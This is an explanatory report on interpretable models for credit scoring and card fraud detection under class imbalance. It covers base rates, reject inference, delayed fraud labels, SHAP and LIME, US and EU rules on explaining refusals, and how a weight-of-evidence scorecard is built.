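# Interpretable models in credit scoring and fraud detection when defaults and frauds are rare

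## What do credit and fraud models predict, and how rare are the events?

Credit scoring uses data about a borrower to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay a loan. Payment fraud detection estimates whether the person making a payment has the right to make it. Both predict one of two outcomes, and in both the outcome that costs money is the less common one. Researchers often study them together for that reason, and because the same algorithms work for both. But defaults are far more common than fraudulent card payments, and the two predictions lead to quite different decisions, which different people have to explain or act on.

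### From a loan application to a decision

When a person applies for a loan, the lender gathers details from the application form, such as income and employment, and usually adds a credit bureau's record of past debts. The number of inputs varies widely. Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset used often in this research, has ten per borrower. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the microlender Monedo had 2,409 for each applicant in Spain. A model uses these inputs to estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period. Failure can be defined in different ways. In Give Me Some Credit it means falling at least 90 days behind within two years, and at Monedo it meant at least three consecutive months of delinquency.

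The lender then compares the PD with a threshold and refuses applicants whose PD is above it. A sensible threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, assume that a lender loses 75% of the amount when a borrower defaults. When it refuses a good borrower, it loses the revenue from that loan, adjusted for what it can expect from lending the money to someone else. On the €10,000 loan, a default would cost €7,500. If repayment would earn the lender €1,000, and we ignore the alternative borrower, expected loss and expected gain balance at a PD of about 12%. The lender would therefore refuse an applicant with a PD of 15%, even though its model estimates an 85% chance of repayment.

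The PD estimate has other uses after that. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders' provisions for losses, and Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, points out that the international Basel rules tie a bank's required capital to its PD estimates. The readers of a credit model therefore include risk managers, supervisors and the applicant, who in many places has a legal right to reasons for a refusal. The lender learns the true outcome months or years later, and only if it grants the loan.

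### From a card payment to an alert

The average fraudulent card payment in Europe in 2024 was €76. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs would handle a payment such as an online purchase of that size. The terminal first checks the card's status, its balance and, if there is a chip, the PIN. The system then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, for example to deny any purchase from an unsecured website. The card issuer authorises any payment that passes both layers.

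Checks continue after a payment is authorised. The system adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending and the location of earlier purchases, and then scores the payment in two ways. Hand-written rules assign fixed scores. For example, a rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A model trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments, label each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and block the card if they confirm fraud.

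Fraud detection systems use trained models at different stages of a payment. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* places the model after authorisation, in near real time, and notes that some recent systems refer the riskiest payments directly to the cardholder, for instance by text message. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, also describe machine-learning models in the real-time stage, where the whole check must finish within about a hundred milliseconds. A fraud score can therefore be used to stop a payment or to start an inquiry into one that has already gone through.

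The threshold also works differently in fraud detection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number that investigators have time to check. Whether the €76 purchase prompts a telephone call therefore depends on its rank among that day's payments, and the same score might trigger a call on a quiet day but not in the busy period before Christmas. Investigators only need the payments ranked in the right order, whereas a lender deciding on a loan needs the PD itself to be about right.

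### Four kinds of result

By convention, the rare event is called the "positive", which means a default in credit and a fraud in payments. Suppose a model scores 10,000 borrowers, of whom 670 will default, and flags everyone who scores above a threshold. The table below, called a confusion matrix, uses invented counts, but the share of defaulters matches the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
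|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaults | 402 true positives | 268 false negatives | 670 |
| Borrower repays | 933 false positives | 8,397 true negatives | 9,330 |
| Total | 1,335 | 8,665 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 6.7%. Recall is the share of positives that the model flags (402 of 670, or 60%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags (933 of 9,330, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives (402 of 1,335, or 30%). Recall and the FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so neither depends on the base rate. Precision is calculated from a column that includes both defaulters and non-defaulters, so it falls when defaulters become rarer.

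Class imbalance means that one outcome is much more common than the other. It makes the most familiar measure, the share of predictions that are correct, close to useless. The model in the table is right in 88% of cases, while a model that flags nobody would be right in 93.3% and catch no defaults.

Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual default rates. Among borrowers to whom a well-calibrated model gives a PD of 5%, about 5 in 100 default. A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, doubling every PD would leave the ranking unchanged but make the break-even calculation for the €10,000 loan badly wrong.

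### How rare is rare?

Researchers test these models on datasets that vary widely. The credit figures below come from Koklev's comparison of five public datasets. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published the card data, now the most widely used dataset for testing fraud models.

| Data | One case is | Event | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | a borrower | bad credit | 30.0% |
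| Taiwan Credit | a card account | default | 22.1% |
| Lending Club | a loan | default | 20.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | a borrower | 90+ days late within two years | 6.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | a company | bankruptcy | 4.7% |
| European card data, 2013 | a payment | fraud | 0.172% |

In credit, then, "rare" often means one case in five, or one in fifteen. Fraud is much rarer. The standard research dataset on card fraud, which covers two days in September 2013, has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or one in 579. The rate across Europe is now lower still. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses figures collected from payment firms across Europe, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, which is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly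 online, and 0.003% for payments made in person. The research dataset's fraud rate is thus about eleven times the current European rate for all cards and two and a half times the rate for remote payments, so a model that performs well on it has not been tested on the greater imbalance in present-day payments.

Fraud rates are lower than default rates partly because they count different things. A default rate is the share of borrowers who default over a year or two, whereas a fraud rate is the share of individual payments that are fraudulent. If a card makes 300 payments a year, a fraud rate of 0.015% per payment amounts to between four and five fraudulent payments a year for every hundred cards, which is fairly close to the lower default rates. But a fraud model has to classify each payment, so its class imbalance is determined by the 0.015% rate.

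Because frauds are rare, most alerts can be false even when few genuine payments trigger one. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* compared four models on the 2013 card data, with the threshold set so that no more than 1% of genuine payments should trigger an alert. All four models caught roughly 80% of the frauds. The best precision was 0.19, so at least four in five of each model's alerts were for genuine payments.

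### Outcomes that stay hidden or come late

A lender can find out whether an applicant repays only by making the loan. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles the 2012 records of the online lender LendingClub: 53,367 loans that had ended, including 8,644 defaults, and 337,277 rejected applications. The rejected applicants make up 86% of the total, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The files also record the credit score and the loan amount differently for accepted and rejected applicants, so the inputs for the two groups do not quite match.

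A lender's records leave out the applicants it refused because they looked risky, so the records understate how often applicants default. To measure the difference, Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% among customers it had accepted in the ordinary way. Defaults are therefore rare in a lender's records partly because of the lender's own earlier decisions.

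This distorts the testing of models even more than their training. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on past accepted customers suggested that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the figure was 21% on a sample of all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found the same problem in real lending algorithms, for both fairness and accuracy.

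Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. How much is lost without it depends on how the lender chose which applicants to accept. If the lender used only inputs that are also in the model, a logistic regression (the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome) needs no correction in principle. If staff overrode the score because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment for debt, the accepted customers differ from the rest in ways that the model's inputs don't capture. Kozodoi and colleagues' method recovered about a quarter of the simulated loss. They judge the potential of reject inference to be modest and see more promise in correcting how models are tested.

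Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, is more pessimistic about one statistical remedy. It requires a variable that helps to predict repayment but had no separate influence on who was accepted. No such variable exists if the lender already selects on every useful characteristic, and Bücker found no usable one in either of two credit applications. Lending at random removes the effect of selection, but two in three of the loans in Monedo's experiment went bad.

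In fraud data, by contrast, nearly every payment eventually gets a label, but the label is late and sometimes wrong. In online commerce the usual evidence of fraud is a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money after a dispute. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the cardholder must first notice the fraud. Many cardholders are slow to do so. In a survey of victims, *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), victims spotted the fraud within an hour in 70% of the 53 incidents discovered through a notification, but in only 39% of the 75 discovered through a card or account statement.

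Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it took to block defrauded cards in a working system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the defrauded cards had at least one further payment within a day.

Payments that nobody disputes are labelled genuine after a fixed wait, perhaps a month. A fraud that the system misses and the cardholder doesn't notice therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment. Investigators' labels arrive sooner but are also biased, because investigators check only the cards that the system has flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues respond by training one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older, fuller data, then combining the two models' scores.

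### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

A model is interpretable if its own structure shows how each input changes the score. The classic example in credit is a scorecard, which assigns points to each range of each input and adds them up. The hand-written rules in a fraud system are also interpretable. A black-box model is too complex for a person to trace, so its users usually add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for a prediction after the model is trained.

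SHAP and LIME are the dominant methods of this kind. SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs. If an applicant's predicted probability of default is 15% and the average is 7%, SHAP might attribute five percentage points of the gap to a recent late payment and three to high card balances. It calculates these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. LIME varies the inputs of one case many times, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The weights of that model serve as the explanation.

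The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not describe it accurately. Koklev recounts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that such explanations can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions call for models that don't need them. An interpretable model also needs inputs that people can understand. The publishers of the 2013 card data protected confidentiality by using principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the original fields with numerical mixtures of them, so even a fully transparent model of those data can give an investigator little to act on.

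Anyone choosing between the two approaches needs to know how much accuracy and money they would lose by using an interpretable model, and whether that loss depends on how rare the event is. Rarity could plausibly reduce or increase that loss. With few positives to learn from, a flexible model may fit noise in the data, and Koklev notes scattered evidence that restricting such a model sometimes improves it when samples are small. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect a trained fraud model to find patterns across many inputs that investigators don't know about or couldn't write down as a rule, and a simpler model might miss those patterns.

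## What must lenders explain, and why is fraud detection treated differently?

The main US and EU rules on credit govern what a lender must be able to tell the applicant and show its supervisor, not which type of model it uses. A black-box model is lawful if the lender can still do both. The duties for payment fraud detection are much lighter. A US card issuer that declines a suspicious purchase does not have to give the cardholder a statement of reasons, and the EU's AI Act excludes fraud detection from the strictly regulated category that includes credit scoring. The difficult cases are those in which a lender rejects a loan application because it suspects fraud.

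### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The main US duty to explain credit decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), an anti-discrimination law of 1974. Under the statute, a lender has thirty days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, revoking it or offering substantially less than the applicant asked for, the applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender can send the reasons at once or tell the applicant that they have sixty days to ask for them. Congress added this duty in 1976 because lenders that must explain their decisions have less room to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their finances.

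Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, adds that the reasons must be the principal ones. It is not enough for a lender to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, covers scoring models in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must relate only to factors that the model actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection with repayment. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

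A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". The applicant learns which factors mattered, but not how much or what change would have led to an approval. Under the commentary, lenders may also use any of several methods to select the reasons from a score, which the next section describes.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision rests even partly on a consumer report, usually a credit bureau's file. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

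Key factors and ECOA reasons can differ, because key factors explain the score and ECOA reasons explain the decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a respectable bureau score because her income is too low for the loan. The key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history, which kept her score from being higher. If the notice listed only those, she might spend a year paying down her cards and be refused again for the same reason. Under the CFPB's commentary, lenders therefore cannot substitute the key factors for the ECOA reasons.

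The two laws also cover different decisions. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone a checking account because of a consumer report. The FCRA requires a notice in this case, but Regulation B does not, because the person did not apply for credit.

### Guidance on complex algorithms, and its withdrawal

Congress wrote these duties with simpler scoring methods in mind, and some lenders now use models whose decisions they can't easily trace. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give accurate reasons. Because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, a lender that uses them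 must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which the CFPB warned in a footnote might be impossible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the wording of the notice. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and lenders could easily be tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB said that if a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted low income. Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably need to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

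The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn.

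The legal duty is the same as before. The circulars created no obligations of their own, and much of what they contained was quotation from the statute, from Regulation B and from the official commentary, all of which still apply. Even the warning against ticking the nearest reason on the form comes from the regulation's own appendix. What lenders have lost is the CFPB's view of cases that the text doesn't settle, such as the applicant's profession or the checking of post-hoc explanations. A lender that derives its reasons from SHAP must still describe accurately what the model scored, but it has no current CFPB guidance on how to show that it has done so. (Whether SHAP can meet that standard when defaults are rare is a technical question, which a later section takes up.)

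The larger change may be in enforcement. In the same notice, the CFPB said it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers. Private lawsuits also remain possible. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, counts 67 withdrawn documents (NCLC, 2025) and has published advice on using them in court.

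### Discrimination rules and state enforcement

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which strongly criticizes the rule, confirms that the rule did not change the section on adverse action notices. The most important change for scoring models is the removal of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. Previously, a lender could defend such a practice only if it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful method couldn't reasonably meet.

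A credit model can have a disparate impact without anyone intending it, for instance by weighting an input that is more common in one ethnic group. The old standard gave lenders a reason to look for an alternative model with similar accuracy and a smaller disparity. That search is arguably easier when each input's effect is visible. Under the new rule, ECOA still prohibits deliberate discrimination, including the intentional use of a neutral input as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but the CFPB no longer recognises claims based on effects alone.

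The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has sued in the federal court for the District of Columbia to have the rule set aside. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB did not follow the proper procedure. NCLC lists the case as pending and notes that the plaintiff did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The federal Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims for mortgages, and many states allow them under their own laws. Steptoe, a law firm that advises financial companies, expects the risk to move from federal supervision to state enforcement and private litigation.

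In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan lender Earnest Operations, which the state accused of failing to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for bankers, the state also alleged that Earnest's adverse action notices were inaccurate and lacked specific reasons. Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law, but agreed to keep a written system of fair-lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its models. The settlement sets no precedent about what counts as an accurate reason. However, the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*,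 is based on the state's general consumer protection statute, which the state can enforce whatever the CFPB decides.

### What bank supervisors look for

Supervisors, unlike applicants, want to know whether a bank can tell when its model is wrong. From 2011, the standard US text on this was a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

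SR 26-2 divides model checking into assessing whether the design is conceptually sound, comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring the model as conditions change. Interpretability falls under conceptual soundness. The regulators write that evaluating the theory behind a model's construction may be important for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank can therefore support a boosted model with evidence about how it behaves, without justifying each of its thousands of branches. The letter treats complexity as adding to a model's inherent risk, so a more complex model needs closer checking, but it does not rule out any method.

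The revised letter emphasizes tailoring more than its predecessor did. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and want banks to match the effort they spend on a model to its importance to the business. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate every model once a year, which suggests that some had thought it did.

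SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers machine learning, including the trained models used in credit and fraud detection, but excludes generative AI, AI agents, and rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. Most hand-written rules in a fraud system would therefore fall outside it, although they can block payments as trained models can.

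### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

In the EU, the applicant's rights come mainly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives people the right to access their data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

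Credit bureaus could argue that these articles didn't apply to them, because a bureau only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. But the lender often doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score, so an applicant might not get an explanation from either. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a woman her score and a general outline of its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted her data, which it regarded as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so in that situation the bureau owes the applicant an explanation directly.

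Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

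In a US notice, the lender can just name a factor, whereas the Court's suggestion implies telling the applicant what would have happened if that factor had been different. Anyone with a scorecard can work this out by hand. With a black-box model, the lender has to run the model again on altered data. This is easy enough to do once, but the answer may depend on which inputs the lender changes.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for the firms that build and use the models. It classes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals as "high-risk", so they must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers must also make these systems transparent enough for the lender to interpret their output. A provider could try to do this with an interpretable model or by adding explanations to a black box.

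These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade body. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support in place first. The amendment is now in force. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system placed on the market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so whether existing models must comply will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

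Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to ask a lender for a clear account of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, when a decision based on that system significantly and adversely affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to have been solely automated, so it can cover a refusal in which a loan officer considered the score along with other evidence. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, apart from the duties on high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it.

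Further rules apply when a European bank uses its own PD estimates to set its required capital, which it needs its supervisor's permission to do. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, the model must predict well, use inputs that form a reasonable basis for its predictions, have no material bias, and be validated regularly, and people must be able to review its results. Under the European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, machine-learning models should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. This comes closer than the consumer laws to favouring simple models. A bank that wants to replace its logistic regression with gradient boosting has to show that the improvement is worth the loss of clarity, so the size of that improvement is important in the later sections.

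### Why a lender might want transparency anyway

Even without these laws, lenders would have reasons to prefer a model that their staff can read. One is the long wait for outcomes. Low default rates make the wait longer, because a bank needs many loans before it can distinguish a rise in defaults from chance. Comparing predictions with outcomes is the best test of a model, but the results arrive after the bank has lent the money. Inspecting the model is one of the few checks available beforehand. For example, if a scorecard gives applicants better scores for missing more payments, an analyst can see that someone has probably coded the data the wrong way round. A fraud team gets at least some outcomes within days, so it needs this kind of check less.

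Transparency also lets people who aren't statisticians object to a model. SR 26-2 notes that business managers may question a model's assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected, and that this improves the model. A branch manager can dispute the points a scorecard gives to self-employed applicants but can do little to challenge a model made of several hundred decision trees. Lenders can also benefit commercially, because an applicant who learns that an error in their file caused the refusal may correct it and return as a good customer.

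But a lender has little reason to extend this transparency to everyone. SCHUFA kept its weights secret because they were commercially valuable, and applicants who know exactly how a model works could adjust their answers to suit it. A lender therefore has its own reasons to prefer a model that its staff and supervisors can examine, but given the choice, it would probably tell applicants much less than the law requires.

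### When a suspicion of fraud requires a notice

US law distinguishes credit from fraud by the kind of decision, regardless of the type of model used. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, which interprets the definition of adverse action, declining a payment at the point of sale is not adverse action if circumstances such as heavy use of a card in a short period suggest fraud. The issuer therefore owes no ECOA notice, however it came to suspect fraud.

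The exception does not cover loan applications. Regulation B lists situations that are not adverse action, and a refusal because of suspected fraud is not among them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action*, a trade association's answer to its members' questions, reads the regulation this way but calls the matter "tricky". If an identity thief made the application, the notice may go to a victim who never asked for a loan, which doesn't seem to be the regulation's purpose. If the lender withholds the notice and its suspicion proves wrong, it has broken the rule. The association leaves the choice to each credit union and its lawyers. Its reading is not a ruling, but it fits the regulation's wording. The official commentary also supports it, because it requires lenders to disclose the specific factor when an automatic-denial factor causes a refusal. The separate duty to send an FCRA notice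 depends on whether the lender relied on a consumer report.

The EU bases the distinction on the system's purpose. According to Leaseurope's summary, the AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, "except for AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The two approaches lead to different results for the loan application.

| Decision about an individual | Must a US lender give reasons under ECOA? | Is the system high-risk under the EU AI Act? |
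|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses a loan because of a credit score | Yes | Yes |
| Lender refuses a loan because it suspects fraud | Yes, on the wording of Regulation B | No, if the system's purpose is to detect financial fraud |
| Card issuer declines a purchase because it suspects fraud | No | No |

The GDPR has no equivalent exception. According to its preamble, EU or national law may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud, but Article 22 covers the same kinds of refusal whether the model predicts default or detects fraud. An applicant who can't use Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore still have a claim under Article 15 of the GDPR.

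### Should fraud detection be exempt?

The usual argument for an exemption is that explanations help criminals. SentiLink's *How can you detect someone's creditworthiness* argues that applying the FCRA to identity checks and fraud prevention would let fraudsters "troubleshoot and improve their schemes". SentiLink sells fraud-detection tools and would bear the costs of such a change, but the mechanism is plausible. A borrower who learns that high card balances lowered their score can pay them down and become a better risk, whereas a fraudster who learns that a new telephone number gave them away can use an older one in their next fraud.

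The argument is strongest for card payments. The amount is usually small, and a genuine cardholder can often resolve the problem by text or phone. A written statement of reasons thirty days later would be of little use to someone whose card was declined at a supermarket.

Loan applications are treated differently, as Citibank's case shows. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) accused the bank of giving certain credit card applicants extra scrutiny, and often refusing them, because of their Armenian national origin. According to the ABA Banking Journal's (2025) summary of the allegations, Citibank flagged surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" from 2015 to 2021, particularly around Glendale, California, because employees believed that such applicants were more likely to commit fraud. Employees called them "bust outs", a term for people who run up debts on a card and disappear. The CFPB also alleged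 that the bank failed to give these applicants accurate reasons. Citibank paid a $24.5 million penalty, and the CFPB (2025) terminated the order in October 2025.

If lenders did not have to give reasons when they suspected fraud, the bank would not have had to answer for giving false ones. The duty to give reasons did not prevent the alleged discrimination, which lasted at least six years, so notices are a limited safeguard. But an exemption for anything a lender labels as fraud would cover exactly the cases in which staff act on a stereotype, and it would give other lenders an incentive to move awkward refusals from the credit model to the fraud model.

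A fraud flag can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Victims of identity theft can have an alert placed on their credit file, which requires lenders to verify an applicant's identity. In a notice to banks, the FDIC, the federal agency that insures deposits, reported that some lenders were refusing these applicants without making any check, and warned that this was unlawful discrimination. Such mistakes are more likely when fraud is rare because, as with card payments, most of the people a fraud screen flags may be honest.

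The American rule seems to draw the line in a better place than the European one, because it depends on what happens to the person and not on what the firm says its system is for. The concern about helping fraudsters is also weaker for these notices, since a US lender need only name the principal factors and can keep its thresholds and weights secret. But if the model flagged a mismatch between the applicant's address and telephone number, a notice saying "We could not verify your identity" may well be true and reveal little, yet a court could find it too vague. Describing the mismatch more precisely would make the notice more useful to honest applicants, but also to thieves.

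## How does a transparent model produce a score and a reason for refusal?

A lender that has to name the principal reasons for a refusal can find them in a scorecard with little more than subtraction, because the scorecard is a table of points and the lender can see how many the applicant lost on each input. More flexible models capture patterns that a scorecard misses, but extracting reasons from them is harder. Even with a scorecard, the reasons can change depending on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

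### Bins and weights of evidence

To build a scorecard, an analyst defines default, cleans the data, and divides each input into ranges, or bins. Monthly income might have five bins, plus one for applicants who left the question blank. Everyone in a bin gets the same points for that input, so the model ignores differences within the bin, but points can rise and fall from one bin to the next, which a straight line can't do. *Weight-of-evidence through shrinkage and spline binning for interpretable nonlinear classification* (Raymaekers, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2021) gives the example of a fraud model that uses the time of day. Payments just before and after midnight should carry almost the same risk, but a straight line from hour 0 to hour 24 gives them similar risk only if it is nearly flat.

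*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds two scorecards from the Give Me Some Credit data and describes the usual rules for bins. Each bin should hold at least 5% of the cases and include both defaulters and non-defaulters. The default rate should also move in one direction from bin to bin, though analysts often exempt the bin for missing values and sometimes the value zero. For example, a borrower with no loans may be risky because there is no repayment record. These rules are industry conventions and aren't legally binding.

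For example, Poretschkin first cut monthly income into six groups of equal size. The default rate rose from 8.80% in the lowest group to 9.12% in the next, then fell steadily to 4.38% in the highest. The initial rise broke the one-direction rule. Moving the cut points to 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 removed the rise.

The analyst then gives each bin a weight of evidence (WoE), which compares how common the bin is among good borrowers and among defaulters:

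WoE = ln (share of all good borrowers in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters in the bin)

Suppose that 10% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters have made one late payment in the past two years. The WoE of that bin is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.30), or −1.10. A negative value means the bin is riskier than average, and zero means average risk. Of the first section's 10,000 borrowers, 670 default, so the bin would contain 933 good borrowers and 201 defaulters. The odds of repayment are 4.6 to 1 in the bin and 13.9 to 1 overall. The WoE is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds, which is one third.

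| Late payments in two years | Share of good borrowers | Share of defaulters | Default rate | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45% | 3.7% | 0.64 | +15 |
| One | 10% | 30% | 17.7% | −1.10 | −25 |
| Two or more | 5% | 25% | 26.4% | −1.61 | −37 |

Analysts also use these figures to decide which inputs to keep. They multiply the difference between the two shares in each bin by that bin's WoE, then add the results to get the input's information value. It is 0.80 in this invented example, which is very high. Income in the real data had an information value of only 0.07, but Poretschkin's hand-built scorecard included every input with a value of at least 0.02.

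### Turning weights into points

A logistic regression now estimates a coefficient for each input:

log odds of repayment = intercept + (coefficient × WoE) for input 1 + (coefficient × WoE) for input 2 + …

If late payments were the only input, the coefficient would be 1, because the WoE already measures how far the bin's log odds are from the average. With several inputs, it is usually smaller because they share some information. For example, someone who pays late also tends to have high card balances. The points in Poretschkin's hand-built scorecard imply coefficients of only about 0.4 to 0.5 for its three counts of late payments, which overlap heavily.

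Suppose the coefficient for late payments is 0.8. Log odds are hard to read, so lenders convert them to points, often with every 20 points doubling the odds of repayment. This means multiplying by 20 ÷ ln 2, or 28.85. One late payment contributes 28.85 × 0.8 × (−1.10), or about −25 points. If a score of 600 represents the average odds of 13.9 to 1, an applicant with one late payment who is otherwise average scores 575, which corresponds to odds of about 5.8 to 1 and a PD of about 15%.

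The result is a table that a loan officer can use with pencil and paper. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this as the historical form of the scorecard. A reader can see how many points each answer earns, check that the points rise or fall as expected, and work out what a different answer would have scored.

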